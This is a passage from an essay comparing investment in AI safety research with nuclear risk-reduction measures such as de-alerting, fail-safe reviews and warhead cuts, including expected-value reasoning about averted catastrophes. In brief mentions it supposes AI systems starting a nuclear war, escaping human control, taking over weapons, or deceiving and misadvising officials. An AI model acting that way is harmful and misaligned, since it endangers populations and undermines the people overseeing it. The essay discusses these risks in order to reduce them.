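Someone who accepts the overhang argument might still prefer to work on AI safety rather than nuclear measures. A well-behaved AI would not try to start a nuclear war, and making AI safe would also reduce the danger from pathogens and from loss of control. On this view, nuclear measures address only one of the many things a dangerous AI could do.

The value of a nuclear programme depends on whether people count all catastrophes or only those involving AI. In the earlier example of 100 possible futures, seven contained a nuclear catastrophe and ten an AI catastrophe, and both totals include the two in which an AI started a nuclear war. A programme that prevented one nuclear catastrophe in ten would avert 0.7 catastrophes on average, of which only 0.2 would involve AI. A programme that prevented one AI catastrophe in ten would avert 1.0. If both cost the same,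 the AI programme would be the better investment. Someone who cared only about AI would choose the nuclear programme if it cost less than a fifth as much, while someone who cared about all catastrophes would choose it if it cost less than 70% as much.

In Scientific American, Vermeer, who proposed RAND's study of AI and extinction, argues for both reducing the number of nuclear weapons and investing in AI safety research, along with controlling powerful greenhouse gases and improving pandemic surveillance. He thinks even people who doubt that AI could cause extinction have reason to support safety research, because it would also reduce smaller harms that are more certain to occur. The same reasoning applies to nuclear measures such as de-alerting and fail-safe reviews, which would also help prevent wars unrelated to AI.

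His recommendation does not settle the dispute about caps, because he gives no target number and does not discuss whether smaller forces would be more vulnerable.

AI safety research would also leave some of the nuclear danger in place. A perfectly obedient AI that helped one state find another's missiles could still frighten the second state into launching, and an honest model could make a mistake that a tired analyst passed on. Nuclear safeguards work regardless of which company or country built the AI, but they don't protect against an AI that uses other weapons.

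The two kinds of work seldom compete for the same people. An officer who redesigns a warning display could not easily switch to research on AI training, and the time presidents spend on arms control does not reduce a laboratory's budget. The two compete more for private donors' money and for the few experts who understand both subjects. If Williams is right that AI developers and nuclear operators know little about each other's work, training more such experts could be an unusually good use of money.

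Governments could begin with the measures that need no agreement from a rival. Fail-safe reviews, separate sensor displays and plans that allow a president to wait all address the risks of deception and faulty advice, for which there is stronger evidence than for an AI takeover of weapons. Large reductions in warheads would take longer, because China refuses to negotiate them and the United States and Russia are preparing to deploy more, but they would do the most to limit deaths if the other safeguards failed.
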